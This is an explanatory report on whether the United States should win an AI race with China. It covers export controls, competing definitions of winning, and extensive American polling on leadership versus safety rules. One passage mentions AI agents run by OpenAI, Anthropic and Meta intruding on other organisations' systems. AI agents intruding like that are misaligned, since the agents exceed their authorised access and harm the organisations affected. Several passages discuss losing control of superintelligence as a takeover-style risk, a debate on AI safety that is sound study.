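# Should the AI race with China be won, and what would winning protect? Public opinion and the arguments

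## What is the AI race, and what would count as winning it?

The AI race is the competition between states, and between firms based in them, to build or use advanced artificial intelligence sooner or better than their rivals. In practice the phrase nearly always refers to the United States and China. American politicians and AI executives use it to argue that the United States must move fast or China will get there first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples from both parties. Republican senator Ted Cruz wants to beat China through innovation and opposes European-style rules for AI developers. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has warned that if the United States falls behind on AI, it will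 "fall behind everywhere".

### The two rivals and what they compete with

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build the leading American models, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. A country's lead is how far its best models are ahead of the other country's, which analysts usually measure in months.

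Building such models takes compute, the chips and processing power used to train and run AI. According to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 percent. The gap in private investment is wider. The Next Web (2026) reported private AI investment in 2025 of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though American companies produced only 50 notable models to China's 30. Private investment is a poor measure of China's total effort because much of the funding there is public. Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, reports that local governments supplied two-thirds of the country's science and technology funding in 2022. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*, China leads in AI publications, patent output and the installation of industrial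 robots, while the United States has more top models and far more AI researchers.

The United States tries to hold China back with export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to another country. Distillation, by contrast, helps a follower catch up. A developer sends a stronger model a great many questions, then trains its own model on the answers to produce similar ones. Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, has reported more than 16 million such exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It is uncertain how much of China's progress distillation explains. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats it as a partial factor, since Chinese labs also publish technical reports of innovations that American AI leaders recognise as real.

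### From the 2017 plan to the DeepSeek shock

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued a national plan for AI. China was to be in step with the world's advanced level by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, in the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The core AI industry was to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than a trillion in 2030. The planners called AI a new focus of international competition and wrote of "first-mover advantage". But their targets concern China's standing in the field and the size of its industry, and none requires China to reach a particular invention before anyone else. The plan's aims included economic growth, care for an ageing population, social stability and national defence.

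According to Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, a US national commission led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt warned in 2021 that without action the United States would probably lose its leadership in AI to China within a decade. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, changed the stated goal of American technology policy. The previous goal was to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but Sullivan said in a speech quoted in CSIS's *Seismic Shift* that he wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

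The US introduced its first broad chip controls on China on 7 October 2022. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security said China used such chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, the rules cut China off from finished AI chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them, and the components of those machines. A chip was covered if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition mattered because training a large model requires thousands of chips working together. It meant that a powerful chip for a games console stayed legal. Sellers could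 apply for a licence, but officials would refuse by default.

The controls covered all of China because narrower ones had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, but shell companies bought the processors instead.

A month after the new rules, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and commercial competition over large language models grew quickly. In September 2024 it released o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Four months later the Chinese firm DeepSeek released R1, which worked the same way, performed nearly as well as the best American systems, and was free to download. *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025) reported that shares in Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, fell almost 17 percent on Monday 27 January 2025, cutting the company's value by nearly $600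 billion. *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American technology companies but welcomed the cheaper methods.

The DeepSeek shock did not settle whether the export controls worked. A Chinese firm had come close to the frontier despite them, which suggests they failed. But DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

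### Five races, and one possible finish line

Since leaving office, Sullivan has written that Washington "needs a clear definition of success" in its technology rivalry with China. Washington has several definitions. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, divide the competition into five races, and politicians who speak of winning may mean any of them.

Their race to innovate, the one most people picture, is the contest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Winning it could mean being first to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, or, more modestly, having the best models at any given moment.

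Being first to superintelligence would end the contest only if it brought a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2014. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, who describes two ways to gain such an advantage. A superintelligence might disable an enemy's military command through cyberattacks, or it might keep improving itself until whoever controlled it had a scientific lead that no rival could close. Wang doubts that either would happen fast enough to be decisive. Chinese labs are close behind, and the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

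Arbel and Tokson go further, arguing that a temporary lead in weapons wins nothing lasting unless the leader uses it to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. They accept that self-improving AI could make a lead permanent, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the self-improvement. This is a forecast about technology nobody has built yet, and people who expect an explosive take-off reject it. Rendall and colleagues add that, on either view, the winning state must be able to control the AI it has made, because otherwise the superintelligence holds the advantage and no country has won.

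Having the best models at a given moment is much easier to verify, but that lead is also much easier to lose, because the leader has to keep renewing it. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google.

The remaining races concern what countries do with AI once they have it. In the race for national security, the winner turns models into better intelligence, faster decisions and more capable autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has called military AI a race in which "speed wins". Kahl and Mitre think the United States is at a disadvantage despite its models, because its security agencies are slow to buy technology and get no early access to the newest systems, while China's policy of fusing civilian and military industry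 helps its army adopt new technology faster.

A country wins the race for economic integration if its factories, hospitals and banks get the most out of AI. American firms excel in software, and China installs more industrial robots. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) treats economic integration as the main race, a "diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint to AGI.

A fourth way to win is to supply the rest of the world with AI. David Sacks said as the White House's AI czar, "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that’s winning." The stack includes everything from chips and data centres to models and technical standards. According to DW, the administration's export plan offers all of it to countries that join an American AI alliance. China competes with cheap infrastructure and models that anyone can download. Kahl and Mitre worry that American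 companies, left to the market, will serve rich partners and leave much of Africa, Asia and Latin America to Beijing.

The last race Kahl and Mitre describe, the race to the bottom, is one to avoid. Each side cuts corners on safety to keep up with the other, which raises the odds of an engineered pathogen, an accidental war or the loss of control over a superintelligent system. Neither side gains by coming first. One remedy is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances so that safety measures can keep up. Kahl and Mitre propose something narrower, that Washington and Beijing share information on AI incidents and safety practices while they continue to compete.

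Of the five races, only the race to innovate has anything like a finish line, and only if superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage. Even then, it may be hard to tell when someone has reached it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, notes a growing debate over whether anyone could recognise when AGI exists. Reaching Sacks's 80 percent market share would not end a race either, because a supplier could lose that share the following year. The races in military and economic use have no natural end, and the pressure to cut corners lasts as long as the competition does.

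### The best model and the slower economy

A country can win the AI race by one definition and lose it by another. Suppose country A has the best model in the world, which raises a firm's output by 10 percent, but only one in ten of A's firms uses it. If all firms are the same size, A's economy grows by 1 percent. Country B's model is some months behind and raises a firm's output by only 8 percent, but half of B's firms use it, so B's economy grows by 4 percent. B has therefore won the race for economic integration, even though A has the best model. A also loses by Sacks's test if B gives its model away and most other countries build on it.

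The result can flip again. Jackson argues for measuring the net benefit accumulated over years, after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. If B's hurried adoption causes failures that reduce its output by 3.5 percent, while A's caution keeps its losses to 0.2 percent, then B's net gain is 0.5 percent and A's is 0.8 percent, which puts A ahead even though it adopted more slowly.

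An advocate of the sprint would say this arithmetic is irrelevant. If A's model can do AI research, a lead of a few months might be enough for A to reach superintelligence, and B's productive factories would not protect it. The disagreement over which race matters is therefore largely about whether such a lead could give a country a decisive strategic advantage. Those who believe this have reason to put nearly everything into the frontier, while those who doubt it should care at least as much about how widely and safely a country uses the AI it has.

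### The prize and the purpose

The prize in the AI race, meaning what the winner gets, could be superintelligence, the best model, a stronger army, a richer economy or a dominant market share. People who agree on the prize can still disagree completely about the purpose, which is what the winner hopes to protect with it.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, supposes in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China, and asks, "Then what?" The United States could sabotage Chinese programmes by hacking, or seek a UN ban on rival systems and enforce it with air strikes. It could also license the technology to Beijing, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth until China catches up. The first two options risk a war to make the lead permanent, and the other two let the lead end. Gwern cites as a precedent the Manhattan Project, the American programme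 to build the atomic bomb before Hitler did. When it became clear that Germany had no serious rival project, that purpose was gone, but the United States continued the work and built the bomb anyway.

Three purposes dominate the American argument about AI. The first is to defend democracy by having democratic countries develop AGI before authoritarian ones do. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both make this case, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), and both their companies stand to profit from it. The second is to keep AI in private hands, so that American companies decide what to build and sell, under light regulation of the kind the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan favours. The third is to give the state power over AI for national security. A congressional advisory commission had a similar aim when it proposed a "Manhattan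 Project-like program" to acquire AGI in 2024.

People who want private companies to control AI and people who want the state to control it can both support an American lead. Either outcome could also bring a concentration of power, in which a small group in a company or government gains control that others can no longer check. A country could then lose the democracy it was trying to defend, even if it reached every goal on the list before China.

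## Do Americans want to win, and would they accept falling behind?

Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, but fewer than half consider it very important. When pollsters make people choose between that lead and rules to keep AI safe, the rules usually get more support. In one survey, almost nine times as many people chose the rules as chose the lead, but in another the public split.

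### How much Americans value leading

The most detailed figures are in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. Pew uses a probability panel, meaning it recruits people by random selection. Many cheaper polls rely on volunteers, who may differ from the rest of the public in ways the pollster cannot detect or correct.

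Pew asked how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Forty-three percent said extremely or very important, 34 percent said somewhat important, and 22 percent said not too or not at all important. Older people cared far more than younger ones. Among those aged 65 and over, 56 percent called American leadership extremely or very important and 11 percent gave it little or no importance, compared with 26 percent and 36 percent of adults under 30. The share calling it extremely or very important was also higher among men than women (50 percent to 36), among graduates than people without a degree (50 percent to 39), and among Republicans than Democrats, by 20 points.

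The public looks more eager in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which describes a survey of 2,000 Americans that spring. Respondents rated the importance of American world leadership in AI development and use from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Thirty-seven percent answered 10, and 72 percent answered 6 or higher. RAND wanted to know whether the public shares the Trump administration's view of AI as a contest the country must win, and called the result "a resounding yes".

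That reading is too strong because a 6 is only one step above the middle of the scale, and someone who chooses it probably resembles the people who told Pew that leadership was somewhat important. With those people included, 77 percent of Pew's respondents consider leadership important, so the two surveys roughly agree. Both found a large group that cares intensely and another that cares mildly. RAND also asked about leadership on its own, so a person could give it a 10 and still put several other goals first.

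RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI. The answers were almost identical to those on the first question, with 38 percent choosing 10 and 72 percent choosing 6 or more. After allowing for sex, education and age, RAND found that people who knew AI products better placed more value on American leadership but were no more or less worried about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that the worry comes from general views of China and has little to do with AI itself. One survey cannot prove that, but the inference fits the results on chip exports below.

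The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked people how important competing with China and several other goals should be in the government's approach to AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the poll, which surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 and also used a probability panel. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy highly. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

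Competition with China therefore came roughly 30 points below human control. Respondents could rate every aim as highly important, so they didn't have to rate competition lower in order to rate another aim higher. The result is close to Pew's 43 percent, although the questions differ, because a person can want the government to compete without caring whether the country comes first. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who took part in the poll, objected to the reasoning behind competing, which she summed up as "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

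Many people may share her objection, but few polls let them express it. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, had the polling firm YouGov survey 1,000 people from 1 to 5 May 2026, in a sample matched to the country's registered voters. When asked about winning the AI race, respondents could answer that AI is not a race because "everyone benefits from technological progress", and a quarter did. Thirty-two percent said winning was very important, 18 percent somewhat important and 10 percent not important, and the rest were unsure. So only half said winning mattered when they could reject the idea of a race. Among Generation Z, the youngest adults, 35 percent said AI was not a race and 20 percent called winning very important, but the sample included only 122 people from that generation.

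### Who Americans think is ahead

In Pew's survey, 36 percent of Americans said China is more advanced in developing AI, and 12 percent said the United States is. 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. The view that China is ahead conflicts with the American lead in compute and top models, but it fits better with China's lead in industrial robots and publications.

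Other surveys also found little confidence in the US position. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 22 percent said the United States was falling behind other countries in AI, 12 percent said it was moving ahead, and the largest group, 34 percent, said it was keeping pace. *What Americans Think About American Power Today* (Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that 63 percent believe China has a technological advantage over the United States, though the question covered technology in general rather than AI specifically.

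An industry poll found nearly the opposite. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted for the technology lobby group, asked 1,978 registered voters in November 2025 who was "leading the race in the development and implementation of artificial intelligence". Forty-eight percent named the United States and 25 percent China.

Several differences between the polls could have contributed. TechNet's voters picked from a list of countries and could not say that two were level, while nearly a fifth of Pew's respondents gave that answer. TechNet asked about implementation as well as development. It also polled only registered voters, seven months before Pew did. None of these differences obviously explains a fall from 48 percent to 12 percent. The most likely reason is that many people have no firm opinion on the matter, so small changes in a question can change their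 answers a lot. A quarter of TechNet's respondents and a third of Pew's said they did not know.

Pew found that women are more likely than men to say that China is ahead, by 41 percent to 31, but less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important. Democrats differ from Republicans in the same way. These group comparisons cannot show how any one person connects the two opinions, but they do not support the idea that fear of being behind drives the wish to race.

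A pollster who asks whether people would risk America's lead assumes they think it has one. Only 12 percent of Pew's respondents did. Many of the others may think the country has already fallen behind, or may never have thought about it.

### Safety rules or the lead

A trade-off question makes people choose between two goals, such as safety rules and a lead over China. The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for more cautious AI development, asked an early one in June 2024. According to TIME, it asked 1,040 people to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". Seventy-five percent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred the careful approach.

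The question's wording favored caution. It described caution as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so voters who feared China had good reason to choose it. It also included no warning that another country might develop powerful AI first. A second question in the same poll dealt with China more directly. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23 percent wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over Beijing. The cautious option would again have protected Americans from Chinese AI, since the restrictions applied to China too.

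The 2025 Gallup survey presented a clearer tradeoff between safety rules and speed. Eighty percent of adults said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly. Nine percent said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules, and 11 percent were unsure. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. Given that aim, the think tank had no obvious reason to want such strong support for rules, which makes the result more credible than a similar one from a group that campaigns for regulation.

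Eighty-five percent of the same respondents agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way, and 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80 percent wanted to keep the rules even if AI developed more slowly, at least 59 percent must have held both views. Most people who wanted the United States to be ahead would therefore accept slower development to keep the rules.

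Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, randomly selected from a national voter file. Eight in ten favoured careful development to manage potential risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Only the option for rapid progress mentioned China, and the careful option did not list losing the lead as a consequence.

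Change Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI regulation even if it meant potentially giving up the American lead to China, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). The firm had asked 2,299 voters a similar question in March 2025, and a majority preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive globally. That is a milder consequence, because companies can lose business without their country losing the lead. Most voters in the 2025 survey also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. Swartz concludes that voters hold both priorities and that most choose safety when they have to pick one.

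Two other polls found much less agreement. In a Napolitan News Service (2026) survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted online on 9 and 10 March, 43 percent said the bigger risk was "letting companies develop AI programs with limited government regulation". Thirty-three percent said it was strict regulations that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader", and 23 percent were not sure. Someone who considered limited regulation the bigger risk could still be unwilling to let China overtake the United States.

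*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent of respondents to the September 2026 Politico Poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents split over whether it was acceptable to slow down, and potentially fall behind other countries, to reduce that risk, with no majority in favor. Some of the people who think AI might destroy humanity must therefore be unwilling to risk the lead to prevent it, or must doubt that an American slowdown would prevent it. That doubt is coherent, because if the danger comes from whoever builds the most powerful AI, a slower United States may only change who builds it.

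### Why the polls disagree

Some of the variation between the surveys comes from people who did not choose a side. Almost everyone in Fox's survey chose one of its two answers, while nearly a quarter of the voters in Napolitan's were unsure. Without the unsure, caution leads 90 to 10 in Gallup's survey, 80 to 20 in Fox's and 57 to 43 in Napolitan's. The surveys still differ widely, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

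The more important difference is between slowing down and falling behind. Someone who told Gallup that safety rules were worth a delay may have assumed that the United States could slow down and still lead, so their answer doesn't show that they would let China pass. The polls with the largest margins, Gallup's and Fox's, did not ask people to accept falling behind. Support for safety was weaker in the Napolitan and Politico polls, which did mention that possibility.

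The Change Research result fits this explanation less well, because a majority chose stricter rules even with the lead at risk. Voters may have taken the word "potentially" to mean that the lead could survive, or they may have suspected that politicians exaggerate the downsides of regulation. The polls also used different samples in different months and asked about different kinds of caution. Gallup asked about maintaining rules, Change Research about stricter ones and Politico about slowing down. A person could easily support maintaining rules but oppose slowing down. Nobody can therefore work out from these polls alone how much mentioning China reduces support for caution.

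They also leave the size of the loss undefined. Falling behind could mean that the best Chinese model is a few months ahead of the best American one, a lead that would matter to investors and the companies involved but might not last. It could also mean that China gains a decisive strategic advantage. A voter could sensibly accept the first for the sake of safety rules but make almost any sacrifice to avoid the second. Two voters with the same values may therefore give opposite answers because they have different losses in mind.

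The evidence suggests that most Americans would accept slower progress for the sake of safety, and that the great majority of those who want the US to lead do not think a lead justifies dropping the rules. It does not settle whether most would knowingly let China move ahead.

### Slowing China instead

Export controls seem to let a country protect its lead without rushing, by holding back its rival, and they are popular. In the American Compass survey, 58 percent wanted to ban all AI chip sales to China, 33 percent would allow sales of only the less advanced chips, and 9 percent would allow sales of the most advanced.

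These figures come from a two-step question. Respondents were first told that in advanced AI chips "the United States is far ahead of China", and then heard arguments for and against selling them to China. The argument for selling was that American firms would come to lead the Chinese market and the United States would gain a strategic advantage. The argument against was that the United States should keep the biggest possible lead, and that China would never let an American company control its market anyway. After choosing a side, respondents were offered a compromise, selling chips a year or two behind the best, with arguments for and against it. Those on either side could then switch to the compromise or keep their original answer.

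This is a fairer test than simply asking about a ban. American Compass campaigns for a complete prohibition, but it presented its opponents' arguments reasonably and published the wording. However, respondents did not have to weigh the sales that American chipmakers would lose or what China might do in return. The 58 percent therefore measures support for a ban presented without these drawbacks, much as RAND's figures measured support for leadership presented without any.

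American Compass asked the 909 respondents who opposed at least some chip sales to China which argument they found most convincing. Among those who wanted a complete ban, 44 percent chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime. Only 17 percent chose the argument that the United States is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead. Those who would sell older chips were more divided. Twenty-nine percent of them were most worried that China would steal the technology and push American companies out, and 18 percent chose the race argument. Many Americans who would deny China the chips, then, want to keep powerful AI from the Chinese government regardless of any race, and they could hold that view even if the United States had no AI industry.

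Support for a ban also does not mean that people want a general break with China. Just before President Trump's May 2026 summit in Beijing, 66 percent of those surveyed wanted him to seek a deal for more economic cooperation, and 12 percent wanted a hard line that would separate the two economies further. American Compass classed 39 percent of respondents as strong hawks because they took the confrontational side on chips, Chinese investment and whether China is a rival or an adversary. Even the hawks favoured more cooperation, by 55 percent to 24 percent.

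Public support for controls dates back to at least 2024. In an AI Policy Institute poll that year, 63 percent said it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14 percent disagreed. The question was about finished models, which a buyer can use immediately, rather than chips, which a buyer can use to train its own. In 2025, Change Research found that most voters supported slowing Chinese AI but had mixed views on whether American policies were doing so.

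### Where Republicans and Democrats part

The parties disagree much more about the importance of the race than about particular safety rules. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compares them on both subjects, using a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters recruited from online panels of volunteers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in another survey whether the government has done enough to regulate AI. The table shows results from both surveys alongside those from the polls above.

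| View | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | 54% | 34% | Pew Research Center |
| Winning the AI race is very or somewhat important | 64% | 39% | American Compass |
| China is more advanced than the US in AI | 30% | 43% | Pew Research Center |
| The US should sell China no AI chips | 67% | 50% | American Compass |
| The US should control exports of AI to adversaries | 72% | 61% | AI Policy Institute |
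| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 53% | 77% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| The government should keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 79% | 88% | Vigers and Lall |
| Developers should have to test AI for safety before release | 72% | 72% | AI Policy Institute |

Republicans put more weight on winning than Democrats do, by 20 points in Pew's survey and 25 in American Compass's. They are also more supportive of restricting exports, though at least half of Democrats agree with them. The parties are equally supportive of mandatory safety tests, but far more Democrats than Republicans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. This may partly be because the president is a Republican.

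Republicans can support both safety tests and a lead over China, but they divide when the two conflict. Swartz reports that in April 2026 more Republicans favoured stricter rules than opposed them, even with the lead at stake, though they were less supportive than Democrats or independents. In the Politico Poll, Trump's voters in particular prioritised staying ahead. When Gallup presented a milder trade-off, between rules and faster development, 79 percent of Republicans chose the rules.

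ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) measures Republican support for AI testing without mentioning the race. ARI is an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, and Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters for it in May 2026. Seventy-one percent said the law should require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17 percent preferred voluntary testing by the companies, and 12 percent wanted no testing standards. The poll also asked voters to choose between two members of Trump's circle. David Sacks had said, "We've got to let the private sector cook", and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had promised to make sure that things stay safe. Voters sided with Bessent by 71 percent to 12, but few people will oppose safety when it is described so generally. The testing question is better evidence because it named a specific legal requirement, but neither question mentioned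 a drawback to the safer option.

It is less clear why Republicans value the lead more. One reason may be that a Republican president has declared that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI, and voters often adopt their party leaders' views. But President Biden also tried to keep advanced AI from China, and Democratic voters did not become equally enthusiastic about the race. Attitudes to China itself probably matter. Chivvis and colleagues cite a 2023 Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey in which 71 percent of Republicans and 52 percent of Democrats called China's rise as a world power a critical threat.

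The parties also disagree about working with other countries. In a May 2026 poll, Fox News (2026) found that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. In Gallup's survey, 58 percent of Democrats but 30 percent of Republicans wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies. But only 19 percent of Republicans wanted the country to develop AI alone, and the rest of those with a preference wanted either the broad coalition or a smaller group of close allies.

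### What people think they would lose

Americans' willingness to fall behind should depend partly on what they expect to happen as a result. In a YouGov survey conducted between 24 November and 1 December 2025, Chivvis and colleagues asked 1,500 adults how their own lives would change if China gained more power than the United States. Fifty-four percent expected no effect, and about 8 percent thought their lives would improve. The other 38 percent expected their lives to get worse, including 14 percent who said much worse.

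Chivvis and colleagues take this as a sign that the public would not accept heavy military, financial or other sacrifices to stay ahead of China. That is somewhat plausible, because politicians who call for sacrifices usually have to persuade people that the alternative would hurt them. But the survey answers don't fully support it. Three-quarters of respondents said it was important to them that the United States has power and influence in the world, and respondents on the whole thought it would be bad if China overtook the United States. People can accept sacrifices without expecting to benefit personally, as they do when they support allies abroad.

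The question also concerned China's overall power, and AI could be a special case. An ordinary shift in power would take years and leave American institutions standing, while the people who most fear losing the AI race imagine a sudden and permanent defeat. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 87 percent of Americans think AI attacks by foreign governments are at least somewhat likely. Someone who expects such attacks might not care which country has the larger economy but still care a good deal about which has the better AI. The Carnegie result therefore counts against the claim that Americans regard second place as a catastrophe in itself, but it doesn't show how they would feel about second place in AI.

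Respondents to the Carnegie survey divided along the same lines as Americans do over the AI race. A narrow majority of Republicans expected their lives to get worse if China overtook the United States, while a strong majority of Democrats did not. Fifty-two percent of people aged 65 or older expected their lives to get worse, compared with 27 percent of those under 30. Some of the younger group may have been describing the present, since a quarter of them believed that China already had more power and influence than the United States, twice the share among the oldest.

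## How much do the answers depend on the question?

Poll results on how fast AI should develop vary as widely as those on the race with China. In September 2026 CBS News and YouGov found that 55 percent of Americans wanted US companies to slow or stop AI development. About a week later Quinnipiac University put the figure at 77 percent. Differences in question wording probably explain much of the gap, but the polls also differed in other ways.

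### Five polls on the pace of AI

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. The margin of error in the table is the most that chance in picking respondents would normally shift a result.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample and reported margin | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 points | What should US AI companies do about the speed of "A.I. research and development"? | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
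| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 points | Should US companies stop or slow down developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, keep current pace 14%, move faster 5%, don't know 4% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 points | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough, or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
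| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 points | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1%, don't know 7% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 points | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" in the US moving too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 59%, about right 33%, too slowly 6%, don't know 1% |

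The gap between CBS and Quinnipiac is too large to be due to chance. The two polls differ by 22 points, and the margin of error for that difference is about 4.3 points (the square root of 2.5² + 3.5²).

Most of the gap is in the share who want companies to stop, which was 12 percent in the CBS poll and 30 percent in Quinnipiac's. The shares who want them to slow down were only four points apart. Quinnipiac's phrase about evaluating safety could easily have raised support for stopping, because it makes the stop temporary and gives a reason for it, while CBS offered only a plain stop. The phrase also implies that nobody has evaluated the systems yet, which may alarm respondents who had assumed otherwise. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) carried the headline that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it", which would have been a poor summary of Quinnipiac's results.

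The polls differed in other ways besides the phrase. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", while CBS asked about AI research in general, which a respondent might take to include work on new medicines. YouGov questions people online, while Quinnipiac has long used telephone interviewers, to whom some people may give more cautious answers. Earlier questions can also affect answers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers about human survival and AI agents harming humanity before those about the pace of development. If interviewers asked the questions in that order, respondents had just been thinking about extinction when they chose a pace. To isolate the phrase's effect, a pollster would have to include it for a random half of one sample and omit it for the other half.

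The other three polls asked people to judge the current pace, not what companies should do. The difference in wording matters most for Republicans. Between 54 and 59 percent of them said AI was moving too fast in the AP-NORC, Economist and Fox polls, but only 41 percent told CBS that companies should slow down or stop. Some Republicans may dislike the pace and still oppose an American slowdown, perhaps because China would continue.

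Fox's 59 percent is the lowest of the three, for at least two possible reasons. Fox asked about the use of AI rather than its development. It also polled in January, before the incidents Hendrix describes in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. The Economist's question produced the highest figure. Its main sentence mentioned only "too quickly" and "too slowly", although respondents could also say the pace was about right. Fewer people probably choose a middle answer when the question leaves it out.

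### Rating, choosing and being unsure

AP-NORC's respondents rated the government's goals for AI one at a time. When people have to choose between goals, the result depends heavily on the alternative. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports two questions put to the same 1,007 likely voters in June. In one, 71 percent gave priority to keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage", and 17 percent to giving developers the freedom to innovate. In the other, 69 percent wanted the government to focus on safety reviews and only 19 percent on helping American companies develop AI quickly, although the question's introduction had mentioned staying ahead of foreign competitors.

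At least 40 percent of the sample must have given both majority answers. These answers are compatible, because a person can value the country's advantage above companies' freedom and still want the government to check what those companies release. A politician could quote the first result to support winning the race, and an opponent could quote the second to support caution.

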